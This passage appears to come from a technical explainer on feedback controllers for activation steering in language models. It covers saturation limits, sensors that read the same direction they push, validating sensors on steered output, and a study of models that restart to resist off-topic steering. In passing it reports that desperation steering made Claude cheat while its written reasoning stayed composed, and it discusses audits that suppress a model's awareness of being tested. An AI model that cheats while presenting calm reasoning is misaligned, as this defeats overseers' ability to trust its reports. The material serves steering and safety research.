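The strength needs a limit, set by tests of coherence and ability. With an integral term, errors keep adding up while the strength is at its limit, and the accumulated sum can then cause a long overshoot. Hashmi and colleagues prevented this by leaving the sum unchanged whenever the calculated strength was outside the permitted range. Their results also suggest that reaching the limit can serve as a warning of failure. Over the full 64 steps, every run that failed to produce the chosen answer reached the limit, while only 8 per cent of the successful ones did. If a homeostat stays at its limit, it should stop steering and another safeguard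 should take over, since continuing the same push probably won't work.

Finally, researchers need to check the model's behaviour with measures that don't use the steered direction. For calm, they could use a classifier to score the tone of each reply and check a log of the agent's actions for cheating or threats. Both checks are necessary because desperation steering sometimes made Claude cheat while its written reasoning stayed composed. To show that the band itself helps, researchers would need to compare the homeostat with capping and with a constant push of the same average strength, on conversations not used to choose the band.

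### When a loop reads the direction it pushes

If a controller adds a calm vector and then reads the same activation along the same vector, it can reach its target even if the vector has no effect on the text. For example, if the reading starts at 2 and the target is 6, the controller adds 4 along the vector. That addition directly raises the reading to 6, so the error is zero whether or not the text becomes calmer.

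Reading at a later layer helps only partly, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward, and a later reading along a similar direction still contains much of it. It is better to read at the same layer before the edit, on the next token, as CLABS does. CLABS edits one layer, and the model computes the next token's activation at that layer from earlier layers, which the edit has not touched. The added vector can then affect the next reading only through the words the model has written. A rise in the reading is therefore some evidence that the text has changed, but Eshraghi and colleagues still needed their outside classifiers to establish that it had changed in the right way.

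A direction can also track something that merely accompanies the concept. When Ding and colleagues restored the reading along the assistant direction after a long session, the assistant's manner did not return. A feedback loop that used that reading as its sensor would have stopped correcting, and its error signal would not have revealed the failure.

The opposite failure is a loop that keeps pushing after the behaviour has changed. Hashmi and colleagues saw this with one of their directions, although their sensor measured the output instead of the steered direction. The sensor counted only capital answer letters, which seemed safe because none of 6,000 valid answers without steering was lowercase. But the steering vector changed the model's format as well as its choice, and 480 of the 580 answers that named the chosen group were lowercase. On those answers, the sensor typically read a final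 probability of about 0.00005, so the controller kept adding to its accumulated error even though the model had already given the answer.

When the researchers added lowercase letters to the sensor, the average strength fell from 4.56 to 3.60, so part of the original steering had been unnecessary. Invalid outputs fell from 9.7 to 8.0 per cent. The gap also fell by 3.8 points, though this difference could be due to chance. As this example shows, testing a sensor only on unsteered text is not enough, because steering may change how the model expresses a behaviour. Developers also have to validate the sensor on steered outputs across the full range of strengths.

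### Models that correct steered text

Like the controller, large models sometimes respond to the effect of steering on their output. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them with sparse autoencoder features for unrelated topics. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability and steered it towards body positions, it began with standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering continued.

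Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of steered answers, and in 3.8 per cent of all answers its later attempt was better than its first. The other four models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, each improved on their first attempt in less than 1 per cent of answers. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 answers. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures would miss any silent corrections.

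The researchers set each feature's steering strength so that the model's first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. In a separate sweep, the model corrected itself successfully most often at strengths slightly below that level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive before the model could recover.

The model can restart without detecting the steering, because reading its own off-topic text is enough to prompt a correction. When McKenzie and colleagues gave off-topic openings to the unsteered model, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases and succeeded in about 95 per cent of those attempts. Steering made correction harder, and the steered model restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of comparable cases and succeeded in about half of those attempts.

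It is less clear why the model stays on topic afterwards. With steering still active, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance without an on-topic opening and 30.4 after an on-topic opening of the same length as the model's correction. The model's own corrected text scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues infer that recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. But the corrected passages came from runs in which the model had recovered. Some of those runs may have been easier to bring back on topic, which could explain part of the remaining difference.

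Twenty-six autoencoder features also seem to contribute to this resistance. Setting them to zero cut restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent of answers, while removing random features did not reduce successful corrections. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track whenever it went off topic raised restarts to 31.7 per cent. Developers could therefore strengthen the resistance as a defence against tampering, but it might then also interfere with steering they had added for safety.

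Nobody has tested how such a model would interact with a feedback controller. The formula for the diffusion model, with a reading in place of the probability, suggests what could happen. At γ = 0.8, b = 0.1 and d = 0.02, a strength of 1.0 holds the reading at 0.6. Suppose the model's corrections lower d to −0.04. Under constant steering, the reading falls to 0.3, so the correction partly succeeds. An integral controller treats the fall as an error and raises the strength to 1.6. This cancels the correction and restores the reading to 0.6, but it also makes the text incoherent if text breaks down at strengths above 1.5.

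The outcome could also be a cycle in which the model corrects itself, the controller pushes harder, the text drifts again and the model corrects itself again. Either pattern would be visible in a log of strengths and restarts. The controller could also respond to restarts by lowering its strength or pausing when the model writes that it has made a mistake. This would be sensible when the steering is meant to improve answers, but in an audit that suppresses awareness of being tested, pausing might bring that awareness back.

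It is uncertain how often these conflicts would arise with emotions or personas. McKenzie and colleagues steered towards topics unrelated to the question, which makes the error easy to spot. A slightly calmer answer still answers the question, so it may never prompt a restart, though strong steering towards desperation might. The researchers name steering towards honesty, harmful content and evaluation awareness as the important untested cases.
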